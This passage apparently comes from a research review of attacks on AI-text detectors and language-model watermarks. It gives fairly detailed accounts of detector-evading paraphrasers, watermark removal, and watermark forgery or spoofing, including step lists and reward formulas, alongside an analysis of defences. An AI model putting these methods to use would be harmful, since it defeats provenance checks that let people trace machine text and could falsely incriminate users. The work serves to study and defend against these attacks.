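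Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a paraphraser by reinforcement learning, using scores from two detectors, RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT. The reward gave evasion ten times the weight of similarity in meaning. They tested transfer on two detectors not used in training, Binoculars and a classifier released with MAGE, a large collection of human and machine texts. The finished model rewrites each text once, without querying any detector.

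The table shows the share of about 14,700 machine-written texts from MAGE detected at a false positive rate of 1%. In the third row, the attacker used RoBERTa-large to pick the best of four ordinary paraphrases, which is a simpler form of detector guidance. The AuthorMist model in this test was also trained against RoBERTa-large.

| Rewriting | RoBERTa-large | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | MAGE classifier |
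|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 11.1% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 72.0% |
| Best of four paraphrases | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 66.6% |
| AuthorMist | 5.6% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 65.1% |
| StealthRL | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.9% |

Three of the detectors missed most of the texts even before the attack, so the last column is the most informative. The MAGE classifier withstood every method except StealthRL, although StealthRL had never trained against it. Guidance at every token also transfers well to other detectors. In its own test, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* lowered the MAGE classifier's detection rate from 76.8% to 14.2% with RoBERTa-large as the guide, while an ordinary paraphrase lowered it only to 61.6%.

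StealthRL evaded detection, but its paraphrases were much worse than ordinary ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5-nano rated them 2.5 for writing and 2.6 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for the ordinary ones. Another model estimated whether each paraphrase and its original implied each other. The average score was 0.32 for StealthRL and 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases, so many of StealthRL's texts no longer meant the same as the originals. Ranganath and Ramesh describe the attack as a stress test, which is fair because few people who care about content could use its output.

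The paraphrases had a perplexity of 149, compared with 27 for the originals, and the AUROCs of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fell to 0.09 and 0.06. These values are far below chance, though the paper describes them as close to it. The two detectors rated the paraphrases as more human than nearly all the human texts, so a detector could flag many of them by their implausibly human scores, as with Shi and colleagues' attack on DetectGPT.

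*Adversarial Paraphrasing* lost much less quality. Its texts guided by RoBERTa-large averaged 4.48 out of 5 in GPT-4o's ratings, against 4.75 for ordinary paraphrases. The paper calls such differences statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap, but the spreads it reports are for individual ratings, not averages. With 100 texts per method, the gap would be nearly three standard errors, so the loss is small but probably real.

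### Why evasion may not transfer

An attack changes the features its target detector measures, so it may not fool detectors that measure different ones. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against a detector that uses only the text's average log probability, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.32, but the median for six detectors fell only from 0.80 to 0.74. A detector based on the rank of each token among the model's predictions was harder to fool. Training against it lowered its own AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.61, but lowered the median to 0.60. Nicks and colleagues conclude that strong detectors rely on features that other accurate detectors also use, so attacks that defeat them transfer better. DetectGPT only partly fits this pattern, because the attack on it transferred best but also greatly reduced its own AUROC, from 0.81 to 0.47.

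Similar detectors also tend to fail together. Training a model to evade RoBERTa-large lowered the AUROC of Originality, which uses the same type of network, from 0.99 to 0.69. GPTZero's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that commercial detectors recognise the effects of instruction tuning. This training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict mostly human-written text, into an assistant that follows requests. Xu and colleagues had both kinds of model continue 256 opening sentences by people and 256 by machines, and submitted only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram. After human openings, GPTZero gave the continuations by Llama-3-8B's base model an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%.

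The two detectors therefore seem to recognise mainly the traces of instruction tuning. A further experiment supports this: when Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model further on ordinary web text, without using any detector, its continuations regained much of their human appearance.

The results from Nicks and colleagues partly fit this explanation. They tested text from a base model, Llama-2-7B. Even before the model was trained to evade detection, two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Winston, did hardly better than chance on its text (AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53). But Originality's AUROC on the same text was 0.99, so base-model text is not inherently undetectable. What a detector recognises probably depends on the machine text in its training data.

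This may also explain why StealthRL failed against commercial detectors. When Xu and colleagues ran its released model on 256 machine-generated texts, the rewrites did not usefully evade either GPTZero or Pangram. StealthRL was trained from an instruction-tuned model to evade two older detectors, so its output may have kept the traces that the commercial detectors pick up.

Xu and colleagues built a paraphraser without using a detector. They had GPT-5-nano paraphrase human passages, then lightly trained base models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. When they applied such a model for up to ten rounds, both detectors rated the texts as steadily more human, but the texts lost more of their meaning each time. For a given loss of meaning, the paraphraser evaded both detectors better than DIPPER, the only other method tested that had much effect on them.

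Two variants did not work. Retraining only a model's last layer gave a much worse trade-off between evading detectors and preserving meaning, so the traces that detectors pick up are more than a few telltale words. A version of GPT-4.1-nano trained through OpenAI's service preserved meaning but remained easy to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect that the service adds its own tuning, but they could not check this.

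Their automatic measure of meaning also misses serious errors. In one example, after ten rounds, a news story about police officers who had built a "crime scene" sandcastle scored 100% human on both detectors and 9 out of 10 for meaning. But the rewrite had the police force say it was "appalled", a word not in the original, and changed the date of an earlier London incident from 2016 to November 2018, so a student or journalist would have to check every detail in such a rewrite.

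### Attacks on watermarks without the key

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* found that guiding a paraphraser to fool an AI-text detector also makes watermarks harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, 29.5% of texts with a green-list watermark remained detectable after an ordinary paraphrase, and 13.1% after one guided by the detector RoBERTa-large. For the Unigram watermark, the rates were 60.9% and 29.4%. Watermark detectors don't measure how human a text looks, and RoBERTa-large doesn't use the green lists, so the effect is probably indirect. The guidance may steer the paraphraser away from its first choices, so that it repeats fewer phrases from the original.

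Paraphrasing removes a watermark more effectively when the attacker targets the watermark. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, assumed an attacker who can collect watermarked text but has no access to the detector or the model's weights. They compared how often each token occurs in 200,000 tokens of watermarked output and in human web text. Tokens that were more frequent in the watermarked output were probably green (favored by the watermark). They then used DIPPER to paraphrase new texts while making the suspected green tokens less likely.

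The attack worked on both Unigram, which has a fixed green list, and SIR, whose lists are supposed to change with the meaning of the preceding text. Rastogi and Pruthi found that SIR's lists vary on text like its training data but stay nearly the same on unfamiliar text, so an attacker can work out much of them by simple counting. Another meaning-based design, Adaptive Text Watermark, did vary its lists on unfamiliar text, and the attack lowered its detection rate by only about 10%. Paraphrases that avoid green tokens lose some meaning. At DIPPER's stronger setting, the similarity score for Unigram texts fell from 0.90 to 0.78, just above the 0.76 that earlier work treats as a faithful paraphrase.

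Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, studied an attacker who knows the watermarking method but has no access to the provider's key, detector or watermarked text. The attacker runs the same method on an open model with their own keys. They can then check which paraphrases remove the watermark while preserving quality, and train a paraphraser to prefer them. By training with many random keys, the paraphraser learns changes that work whatever key the provider uses, such as not repeating sequences of tokens from the original.

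Diaa and colleagues tested four word-level watermarks, including the green list and Aaronson's scheme, at a p-value threshold of 0.01. The tuned paraphrasers evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time when trained on the watermark being tested, and at least 94.3% when trained on a different one. The attack cost less than $10 in computing. A language model judge rated the text about as highly as GPT-3.5's ordinary paraphrases. According to the researchers, the attack transfers between watermarks because all four are embedded in the choice of tokens.

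Their measurements also weaken the argument that longer texts will remain detectable. At about 500 tokens, green-list texts paraphrased by an untuned Llama-2-7B had a typical p-value of 0.10, while those paraphrased by the tuned version had a typical p-value of 0.4. If the score grows with the square root of the length, text from the untuned model would reach a p-value of 0.01 at about 1,600 tokens, and text from the tuned model at about 40,000. The estimate for the tuned model is very rough, because a p-value of 0.4 is hardly distinguishable from no signal.

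An attacker can also target the watermark without knowing which method the provider uses. *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes SIRA, an attack that targets hard-to-predict words because they tend to carry the watermark. SIRA uses an open model to measure each token's self-information, −log p for a token with probability p, and blanks out the least predictable tokens, which make up most of the text. The model then fills the gaps, using an ordinary paraphrase of the text as a guide to the meaning.

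On texts with the Unigram watermark, SIRA evaded detection 96% of the time. It succeeded 80% of the time when the same number of tokens were blanked at random, and two ordinary paraphrases in a row succeeded 56% of the time. Much of the gain comes from blanking and refilling the text, and the rest from the choice of tokens. The attack still leaves some of the watermark signal. In a similar test, the average z-score fell to 1.85, compared with 3.75 after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.12 for human text. With that much signal per token, a text of about 1,100 tokens would reach the usual detection threshold of 4, so SIRA is less effective on long texts than its success rates on 230-token texts suggest.

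The table compares the share of texts still detected after an ordinary paraphraser with the share still detected after an adaptive attack in the same study. The first three rows use a nominal false positive rate of 1%, while the SIRA rows use each detector's default threshold.

| Watermark | Adaptive attack | Ordinary paraphraser | Adaptive attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Estimated green list | 62.8% (DIPPER) | 0.2% |
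| SIR | Estimated green list | 24.0% (DIPPER) | 3.8% |
| Aaronson's scheme | Training with the attacker's own keys | 13.9% (GPT-3.5) | 2.7% |
| Unigram | SIRA | 36.1% (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| SIR | SIRA | 41.2% (GPT-4o) | 1.2% |

In every row, the detection rate after the adaptive attack is at most about a fifth of the rate after the ordinary paraphraser. Unigram, which did best against ordinary paraphrasing, lost almost all of its detectability. Tests with standard paraphrasers are therefore a poor guide to how well a word-level watermark would withstand an attack prepared against it. None of these studies attacked a sentence-level watermark, so the comparison does not show how well those would hold up.

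### Defences and attacks they have not seen

One defence is to train detectors on paraphrased text. RADAR does this by training a detector and a paraphraser against each other, so that each improves in response to the other. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*'s tests, ordinary paraphrasing raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88, but the AUROC was only 0.77 when RoBERTa-large guided the paraphrasing. At a false positive rate of 1%, RADAR caught only 12.4% of the texts before any attack and 4.4% after the guided one. RADAR is robust to ordinary paraphrasing, but this is of little use at the low false positive rates a school would need.

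DAMAGE, a 2025 classifier, was trained on the output of many "humanizers", commercial tools that rewrite machine text to evade detectors. Two of its three authors also wrote the technical report on Pangram. A year later, Xu and colleagues' paraphraser still evaded Pangram.

A classifier trained on known rewriters learns the traces they leave. A new rewriter may leave different traces, or fewer, and the classifier has no examples of them to learn from. Results from RAID, a benchmark that tests detectors on many kinds of text and attack, support this. According to Ranganath and Ramesh, no detector withstood every attack.

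Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) designed *Triospect* to avoid relying on any particular rewriter's style. They reason that most attacks change a text's wording but keep its ideas. Triospect therefore has a language model make two extra versions of each text. One, such as a summary, keeps the ideas in plain wording, and the other keeps the wording but replaces the ideas, for example with placeholders. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT scores all three texts. A statistical model fitted to human and machine examples then uses the three scores to classify the original as human or machine text.

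Bao and colleagues tested Triospect on the adversarial part of RAID and on their own set of 16,000 texts, which includes machine texts "humanized" by people, commercial tools and language models. Compared with a strong existing detector, Triospect improved AUROC by 22.3% and the detection rate at a low false positive rate by 13% on the humanized texts. On RAID, the gains were 9.1% and 22%. These are useful gains against a wide range of attacks, but none of the attacks trained a rewriter on Triospect's score. Triospect also depends on the rewritten text keeping the original ideas. StealthRL's paraphrases often changed the meaning, which could disturb the signal that Triospect adds.

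Other defences look for stable features of human or machine style. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) repeats Nicks and colleagues' training and argues that the resulting models keep a recognisable style, which a detector can learn from a few examples. In *HLPD*, Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) trained a scoring model to prefer human originals to machine revisions of them. On human texts revised by language models that were told to sound human, its average AUROC was 24.5% higher than GPTZero's.

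A better detector can also help attackers, since the attacks that transferred best had often been trained against strong detectors. Dai and colleagues showed this by using their own scoring model in an adaptive attack on GPTZero.

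## Spoofing experiments: false attribution of text to a watermarked model

A forged watermark can damage the provider's reputation or, if the watermark encodes a user number, incriminate an individual customer. An attacker can learn the watermark from samples of the model's output, alter text that the model wrote, or use the detector's results to guide the writing. These attacks require very different amounts of data and access, and a defence against one may not stop another.

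### Learning the green lists from samples

With a fixed key, the server makes the same tokens more likely whenever a context recurs, so an attacker can find them by counting. Suppose a model without a watermark would follow "very" with "small" 5% of the time. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the watermark raises this to about 13% if "small" is green after "very" and lowers it to about 2% if it is red. In 100 occurrences of "very", the attacker would see "small" about 13 times if it is green and about twice if it is red.

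A forger also doesn't need the complete lists. A 200-token text reaches z = 4 with 75 green tokens, compared with the 50 expected by chance. A forger who can place a known green token at one position in six, and leaves the rest to chance, will reach 75 on average.

Sadasivan and colleagues made early estimates of this kind in 2023. According to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they estimated the green list at h = 1 by counting pairs among 181 common words. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that the attack required a million queries to the model.

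Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the process and made it much cheaper. Their attacker knows the watermarking method but has neither the key nor access to the detector:

1. Send the watermarked model many prompts and collect its answers.
2. Have an ordinary open model answer the same prompts, for comparison.
3. For each token and context, divide the token's frequency in the watermarked answers by its frequency in the ordinary ones. A ratio below 1 gives a score of 0. A higher ratio gives a score that rises with it, up to a maximum of 1.
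4. Have the open model write the forgery, adding a multiple of each token's score to its logit.

The attack mainly targeted SelfHash, the rule that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended because a single edit does little damage to it. SelfHash looks at the candidate token and the three tokens before it. Most sequences of four tokens are too rare to count, but the attacker rarely needs them, because the rule hashes each token separately and uses only the smallest result, together with the candidate's own hash. At most one of the three earlier tokens therefore affects the candidate's colour, so it is enough to count how often the candidate appears with a given token somewhere among the three before it.

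At ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, the queries cost less than $50. The attacker could then produce any number of forgeries, and the detector classified over 80% of them as watermarked. Results were similar when the attacker had to paraphrase a given text while adding the watermark.

An attacker can also use the stolen scores to remove a watermark, by subtracting them from a paraphraser's logits instead of adding them. On long texts, this raised a standard paraphraser's success rate against SelfHash from almost zero to over 80%, while none of the other methods tested reached 25%.

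Success depends heavily on how much watermarked text the attacker has. Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on an ordinary green list with 2.2 million tokens of watermarked output, and 91% of the forgeries passed as watermarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 10,000 texts, deliberately fewer than earlier attacks had required, and only 6% to 19% of the forgeries passed at a false positive rate of 1%.

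Adaptive Stealing, the paper's own version of the attack, raised this to between 36% and 48%. It makes a separate estimate for every combination of context positions. At each step, it uses the estimate that best matches the collected samples for the likely next tokens, whereas the earlier attack mixes its estimates in fixed proportions. The forgeries still scored only about 2.7 on average, compared with 8 to 9 for the model's real output, so most would fall below the usual detection threshold of 4.

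Providers can make a watermark harder to learn by switching between several keys, because the biases then partly cancel out. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, three keys cut the forger's success from 91% to 13%, and more than seven cut it to almost zero. But using several keys also gives attackers a new way to remove the watermark. The attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly, tallies the next tokens and draws from the tally, which approximates the model's unwatermarked probabilities. This worked 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven. Pang and colleagues found no number of keys that defeated both attacks, and they recommend limiting how many queries each user can make.

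### Training a model to reproduce the mark

Counting requires guessing which earlier tokens matter. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues avoided this with distillation, training one model on another's output. A model that learns to imitate watermarked text also learns some of the text's bias in word choice.

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) isolates and amplifies that bias. It fine-tunes a small open model on 10,000 watermarked texts and compares the model's logits with those from before fine-tuning. Averaging the differences over many contexts removes most of what the model learned about particular subjects and leaves the systematic preferences. DITTO computes one average over all contexts and another for each short sequence of preceding tokens, giving frequent sequences more weight. It adds the result, multiplied by 4.5, to the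 logits of the original small model, which writes the forgery.

The table compares forging attacks at stated false positive rates. The ranges cover different models and kinds of prompt.

| Attack | Watermark | Samples | False positive rate | Forgeries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, as run by Pang and colleagues | Green list | 2.2 million tokens | 0.1% | 91% |
| Counting, as run by Zhang and colleagues | Green list | 10,000 texts | 1% | 6–19% |
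| Adaptive Stealing | Green list | 10,000 texts | 1% | 36–48% |
| DITTO | Green list | 10,000 texts | 1% | 70–99% |
| DITTO | Green list | 10,000 texts | 0.1% | 51–97% |
| DITTO | SynthID, creative writing | 10,000 texts | 1% | 84–89% |
| DITTO | SynthID, book reports | 10,000 texts | 1% | 6–13% |

DITTO's forgeries were often about as detectable as genuine watermarked text. Even with a strong green-list watermark (δ = 3), the detector caught only 68% to 82% of genuine watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 34% to 93% of forgeries made by plain distillation without the amplification step. With 4,000 samples instead of 10,000, the detection rate for DITTO's forged book reports fell from 70% to 49%. When the victim model and the attacker's model came from different families, the detector flagged 43% to 55% of DITTO's forgeries.

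These figures are somewhat inflated. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the detector also flagged 8% to 14% of texts that the small models wrote with no watermark and no attack. DITTO's results are still too far above 14% for false positives to explain them.

The SynthID results are the most surprising because SynthID leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys, and Pang and colleagues had written that stealing would not work on rigorously unbiased watermarks. But if a provider uses only one key, the text still has a bias that can be learned. DITTO learned it on creative writing but failed on book reports, where its results of 6% and 13% were close to the 7% and 9% for ordinary text. An and colleagues conclude that DITTO has a universal ability to imitate such biases, but their book-report results contradict this.

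They also judge quality by perplexity, which was lower for most of the forgeries than for genuine text. Repetitive text has low perplexity too, so this is weak evidence that the forgeries are good. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test, in which the attacker must rewrite a given text so that it carries the watermark and keeps its meaning. On a variant of the green-list watermark, the detector accepted 94% of DITTO's rewrites, but only 56% were both accepted and above a minimum similarity to the original.

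RLSpoofer itself needs just 100 unwatermarked texts and the versions into which the watermarked model has rewritten them. It trains a paraphraser by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token of

(1 − p_max) × ln(P(token given the watermarked version) / P(token given the original))

Both probabilities come from a model the attacker runs. The logarithm is large for tokens that become more likely when this model is given the watermarked version instead of the original. The factor p_max is the probability of the most likely token, so the reward is concentrated where several words are plausible. Further terms reward similar meaning and direct imitation of the watermarked versions.

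The next table shows the share of 400 rewrites that passed the detector and kept their meaning. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. SWEET and EWD are green-list variants that account for entropy, PF, like Aaronson's scheme, acts on the random draw, and PMark works on whole sentences.

| Watermark | Distillation, 10,000 pairs | DITTO | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 57.0% | 36.5% | 58.0% |
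| SWEET | 37.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| EWD | 51.3% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| Unigram | 28.0% | 2.3% | 54.8% |
| PF | 6.0% | 3.5% | 62.0% |
| PMark | 21.5% | 16.5% | 36.3% |

RLSpoofer gives up some quality for this. On EWD texts, a language model rated its rewrites 6.7, compared with 7.7 for plain distillation.

These results should be treated with caution because the success measure isn't tied to a fixed false positive rate. A rival attack that almost never forged the green list (1%) still reached 17.5% on PMark, so PMark's detector may have flagged many texts regardless of forgery. The sample is also small. Its 100 texts of 500 tokens total 50,000 tokens, a quarter of what Rastogi and Pruthi used to estimate a single fixed list.

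A paraphraser trained on SWEET texts fooled PF's detector 47% of the time, while one trained on PF texts fooled SWEET's 0.25% of the time. The 47% is surprising because learning one secret pattern should not help with an unrelated one. The test implementations may have shared random numbers, or the training may have changed another property of the text that raises PF's score, such as repetition. Testing a paraphraser trained on unwatermarked rewrites would show how much of the success is real forgery.

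### Changing a few words in a genuine text

Piggyback spoofing needs no learning, only one genuine text and a few edits. The watermark can survive these edits, as the 200-token example with 90 green tokens and h = 1 shows. Suppose an attacker reverses the meaning by replacing three words, each a single token. Each replacement disturbs two scored positions, so the edit disturbs at most six. In the worst case, all six change from green to red, which leaves 84 green tokens and lowers z from 6.5 to about 5.5. On average, 45% of the disturbed positions were green before and 25% are green afterwards, so the text loses about one green token and z falls to 6.3. Even at h = 4, where three replacements disturb up to 15 positions, the worst case leaves 75 green tokens and a z just above 4.

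Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. After the edits, 94% of the texts still had a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be both fluent and wrong. In one example, the edits changed Alan Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950 and made him American, and the paragraph's z-score stayed at 5.98.

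They also inserted offensive words at random until the watermark disappeared. For every watermark tested, the median text kept its watermark after insertions of more than 20% of its length, or 40 words in a text of 200 tokens. This agrees with the example, where 40 insertions would leave about 92 green tokens among 240, which still gives a z of 4.8. After the insertions, OpenAI's moderation model rated the typical text as a violation with a confidence above 0.8, compared with about 0.01 before.

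The attack requires one query, and neither rate limits nor changing the key would stop it. But the attacker has to start from text that the model will generate.

### Forging with the detector's help

An attacker who can query the detector can forge watermarked text without having samples of it. A local model generates the text one token at a time, and at each position the attacker submits the text with several candidate tokens and favours those that raise the score. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the detector accepted 98% of these forgeries as watermarked for the green-list and Unigram schemes, and 85% for a sampling watermark. The attack took about three queries per token, or about 600 for a 200-token forgery. The same method removed watermarks at least 96% of the time when the attacker favoured tokens that lowered the score.

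Teachers, journalists and people accused of using a model have good reason to want a public detector, but every answer it gives also helps an attacker. If the provider returns only yes or no, it hides the effect of a single token but still lets forgers check their work. If 40% of someone's learned forgeries pass, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the first five will pass.

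Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the score. Replacing one token changes z by at most

Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

which is 0.33 in the 200-token example with h = 1. Noise several times larger hides whether a particular token helped. An attacker could average the noise away by asking about the same text repeatedly, so the server derives it from the text and a secret key, and the same text always gets the same noise. With the noise set to four times Δ, forging success fell from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

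Most of the harm the noise does to detection does not show up in the accuracy figure. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 4Δ, or 1.3, the scores of unwatermarked texts have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1. A threshold of 4 would then flag about 7 in 1,000 of them instead of 3 in 100,000. Restoring the original rate would require a threshold of 6.6, just above the score of a genuine watermarked text with 90 green tokens (6.5). The noise is therefore much better suited to a detector that gives rough guidance than to one whose results support accusations. Pang and colleagues add that the noise protects less well against watermark removal, and that an attacker who replaces many tokens at once could still learn from the detector's answers, but would need many more queries.

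### Why protection against removal can help a forger

When a watermark tolerates edits, the detector has difficulty telling that a text was edited. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how well the scores of ordinary watermarks separate altered texts from intact ones. They altered texts through random word replacements and reversals of sentiment, and allowed the detector to flag 1% of intact texts as altered. The detector caught at most 23% of altered texts with the green-list watermark, 17% with Unigram, 13% with SynthID and 11% with the meaning-based SIR. With SIR, it caught none in half the tests.

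Context width (h) creates a separate trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal. Jovanović and colleagues confirm that a plain green list with h = 3 is harder to forge but easier to remove than one with h = 1. SelfHash was meant to avoid this trade-off, but their attack shows that it does not. Their removal results also weaken the case for accepting some risk of forgery to make the mark harder to remove, because an attacker can use what they learn from the samples to remove the mark as well as forge it.

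*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* proposes SEEK, which tries to ease this conflict by letting several tokens in the context support detection independently. An edit to one of them then does less damage, and the context doesn't have to be narrowed, which would make the watermark easier to learn. SEEK addresses removal and learned forgeries, but it doesn't protect against piggyback spoofing, which exploits the watermark's intended ability to survive small edits.

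### Marks that depend on the meaning

One way to stop piggyback spoofing is to make the watermark disappear when the meaning changes. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes a single green list from the meaning of the whole text. The server generates an answer without a watermark, derives the list from it, and then paraphrases the answer while favouring green tokens. The detector derives the list again from the text it receives. If the meaning is the same, the two lists should be nearly identical.

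Ordinary embeddings don't work for this because they hardly change when a few words turn praise into abuse. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their network using the same kind of loss as SemStamp's encoder, but with a maliciously edited version of the text in place of the unrelated sentence. The edits reversed the sentiment of all or half of the text, or inserted hate speech.

After such edits, the watermark's AUROC fell to between 0.19 and 0.38, while four other watermarks stayed between 0.90 and 1.00. The new watermark's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on unedited text and between 0.67 and 0.81 after paraphrasing, which is no better overall than the others. A version that derived its lists only from the preceding words, instead of the whole text, did much worse when the edits were confined to the second half, because nothing before them had changed.

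The training covers sentiment and hate speech, so the defence is unlikely to respond to a changed date or nationality like those in the Turing example. It also helps anyone who wants to hide the origin of hateful text. They can ask for a harmless article and add the abuse themselves, which removes the watermark. The provider avoids blame for the result but can no longer show where the text came from.

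Liu and colleagues also ran a small learning test, in which they generated 5,000 watermarked versions of one text and checked how many of the most frequent tokens were green. The share was 53% to 66%, compared with 80% to 82% for the green list. About half the vocabulary was green, so guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging, but none of the learned attacks described above uses such a simple count.

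In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same network further, rewarding it directly when the watermark survived a paraphrase and disappeared after a malicious edit. The AUROC after paraphrasing rose to at least 0.95, and the AUROC after hate-speech insertion fell to between 0.01 and 0.05.

Those last values are suspiciously low, because texts that have merely lost their watermark should give an AUROC near 0.5. The network probably responds to the hate speech itself. Paraphrased texts were also easier to detect than unedited ones in three of four settings, which suggests that it responds to paraphrasing too. An and colleagues anticipated such shortcuts and added a penalty for treating edited texts without a watermark differently from other unwatermarked texts. The penalty reduced the problem but did not remove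 it. They list learned forgeries among the attacks they have not tested.

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) keeps the watermark after a malicious edit and is meant to expose the edit. A trained network produces two sets of token preferences, which agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text. The server uses the standard set unless the model's own output turns malicious, in which case it switches to the alternative set. When the detector finds malicious text, it checks which set the tokens follow. Malicious text that the model wrote should follow the alternative set, while a harmless answer that someone later made malicious should still follow the standard one.

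DualGuard separated altered texts from others with an average AUROC of 0.93, while the other watermarks tested performed close to chance. But at a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 26% and 35% of altered news texts for the two models tested, and 57% and 78% of altered book summaries. Its AUROC was about 0.87 for distinguishing malicious text produced by the model from malicious text introduced by a later edit. Li and colleagues kept only altered texts that a classifier rated as malicious, so these results don't cover false statements in polite language.

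### Separate marks for origin and integrity

A provider can also embed two marks in a text, one that survives edits and shows where the text came from, and one that breaks when someone edits the text and so reveals the change. Bileve does this with a statistical watermark and a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create. It signs the opening of the text and hides the signature's bits in the words that follow.

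Feng and colleagues tested Bileve, a rival to their own design, and found serious practical problems. The signature covered only the first 44 tokens, and the 512 tokens that carried its bits had no protection. Verification failed on 91% of unaltered texts, because Bileve signs the model's tokens, and the tokeniser may split the same text differently when the detector reads it back. When the detector received the original tokens, every text passed. Forcing the text to carry exact bits also raised perplexity to 62, compared with about 10 for their own design.

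That rival, Cocktail, replaces the signature with a second statistical mark. It uses the same kind of sampling as SynthID, in 30 rounds per token. In each round, the key colours about half the vocabulary green and the rest red, and the server shifts some probability from red tokens to green ones. If the green tokens together hold 60% of the probability, each green token's share rises by 40% and each red token's falls by 60%. Averaged over the random colourings, each token's probability stays the same.

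The previous token alone determines the colours in some rounds, which makes a robust mark, and the entire preceding text determines them in the others, which makes a fragile one. Changing one word disturbs the robust mark at two positions and the fragile mark at every position from there on. The detector reports a text as intact if both scores are high, as tampered if only the robust score is high, and as unwatermarked if the robust score is low.

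Cocktail detected tampering in 89.5% to 100% of altered texts and wrongly flagged 1% of intact ones. After paraphrasing, the robust mark identified 79% to 92% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%, roughly the same range as the ordinary watermarks in that test. Giving the robust mark more rounds improves detection after paraphrasing but slightly weakens tamper detection.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits near the end of a text disturb only the last part of the fragile mark. In one of their examples, an intact text has a fragile score of 9.6. An edit that destroyed the mark in the final tenth would lower this to about 8.7, which would probably still count as intact. A forger who wants to reverse a conclusion can often do so near the end. Edits near the beginning disturb much more of the mark. Someone who quotes an answer without its first sentence changes the preceding text at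 every later position, so an honest excerpt would look tampered with. The detector also cannot distinguish a corrected spelling from a reversed conclusion.

Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker who learns to forge the watermarks could copy the robust one but would struggle to copy the fragile one, because the same preceding text almost never occurs twice. Forgeries would then show up as tampered, but the team did not test this. A public detector that returned both scores would undermine the protection, because a forger who adds one token at a time leaves the preceding text unchanged and could raise both scores together.

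### Telling learned forgeries from genuine text

Learned forgeries may also be detectable because the attacker's knowledge of the watermark is incomplete. A forger knows the colours of tokens in common contexts but has to guess in rare ones, whereas in genuine text the server favours green tokens in both. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) turns this difference into a statistical test for forgery. The test needs no change to the watermark, so a provider could apply it to texts already in circulation.

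A forger with more samples would have fewer gaps in their knowledge of the watermark, so the test would have less to detect. The test can't detect piggyback spoofing, because nearly all the green tokens in such a text come from the real model. A forger who queries the detector at every step doesn't need to guess in rare contexts either, so access to the detector would still need to be limited.

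## What has been proved about removal and spoofing

Experiments show how well a watermark or detector withstands the attacks researchers have tried. A proof can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only where its assumptions hold. Some theorems prove limits on what any detector can do, while others guarantee that a particular watermark survives a defined set of changes or resists forgery.

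### A limit for detectors without a key

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For any set of texts, we can compare the probability that a human-written text is in the set with the probability that a machine-written text is. TV is the largest possible difference between the two. It is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

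A detector flags some set of texts. The model's probability for that set is the TPR and people's is the FPR, so the two can differ by at most TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The TPR also can't exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that these two limits allow gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The last column of the table uses a formula from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which puts the lowest possible error rate at (1 − TV)/2 when half the texts are machine-written.

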